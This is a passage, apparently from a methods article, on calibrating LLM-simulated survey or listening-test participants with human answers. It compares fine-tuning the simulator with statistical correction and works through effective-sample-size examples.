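Researchers can also train the simulator itself on human readings, which might help it predict individual scores better. The correction cannot improve individual predictions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) cites work by Kolluri and colleagues, who fine-tuned two models on about 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. The models' errors in predicting new experiments were 30% and 26% lower than GPT-4o's.

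But a smaller error does not guarantee a correct average or a fair comparison. *This human study did not involve human subjects* cites a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90% accurate. When the researchers used these labels in a regression as if people had supplied them, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happens when the errors are related to what is being studied, for example when a simulated listener trusts one assistant's style slightly too much. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using these models in economic research, concludes that simulated participants can amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

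Krsteski and colleagues tested fine-tuning and correction together. Averaged over the three questions, simulations were off by 35% when the models had been fine-tuned on earlier rounds of the same surveys, and by 86% when they had been fine-tuned on other survey data. The weighted correction reduced both errors to about 3%. Most of this improvement came from the 100 human answers, whose plain average is already unbiased.

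Krsteski and colleagues recommend using most of a fixed set of human answers for correction rather than for fine-tuning the simulator. The formula for the variance suggests why. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 human answers and a simulator that correlates with people at 0.4. Using all the answers for correction gives an effective sample size of about 1,190. If the researcher uses half of them for fine-tuning and this raises the correlation to 0.5, the remaining 500 give an effective sample size of only about 670. Fine-tuning would have to raise the correlation to 0.76 to match the original 1,190.

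Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid some of this loss by using each human reading for both training and correction. They repeatedly train the predictor on part of the human data and measure its errors on the rest. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside a fixed share for training. Fine-tuning can also be worthwhile over many studies, because a developer can use the same fitted simulator for several speakers, though each speaker still needs its own human readings for the correction.
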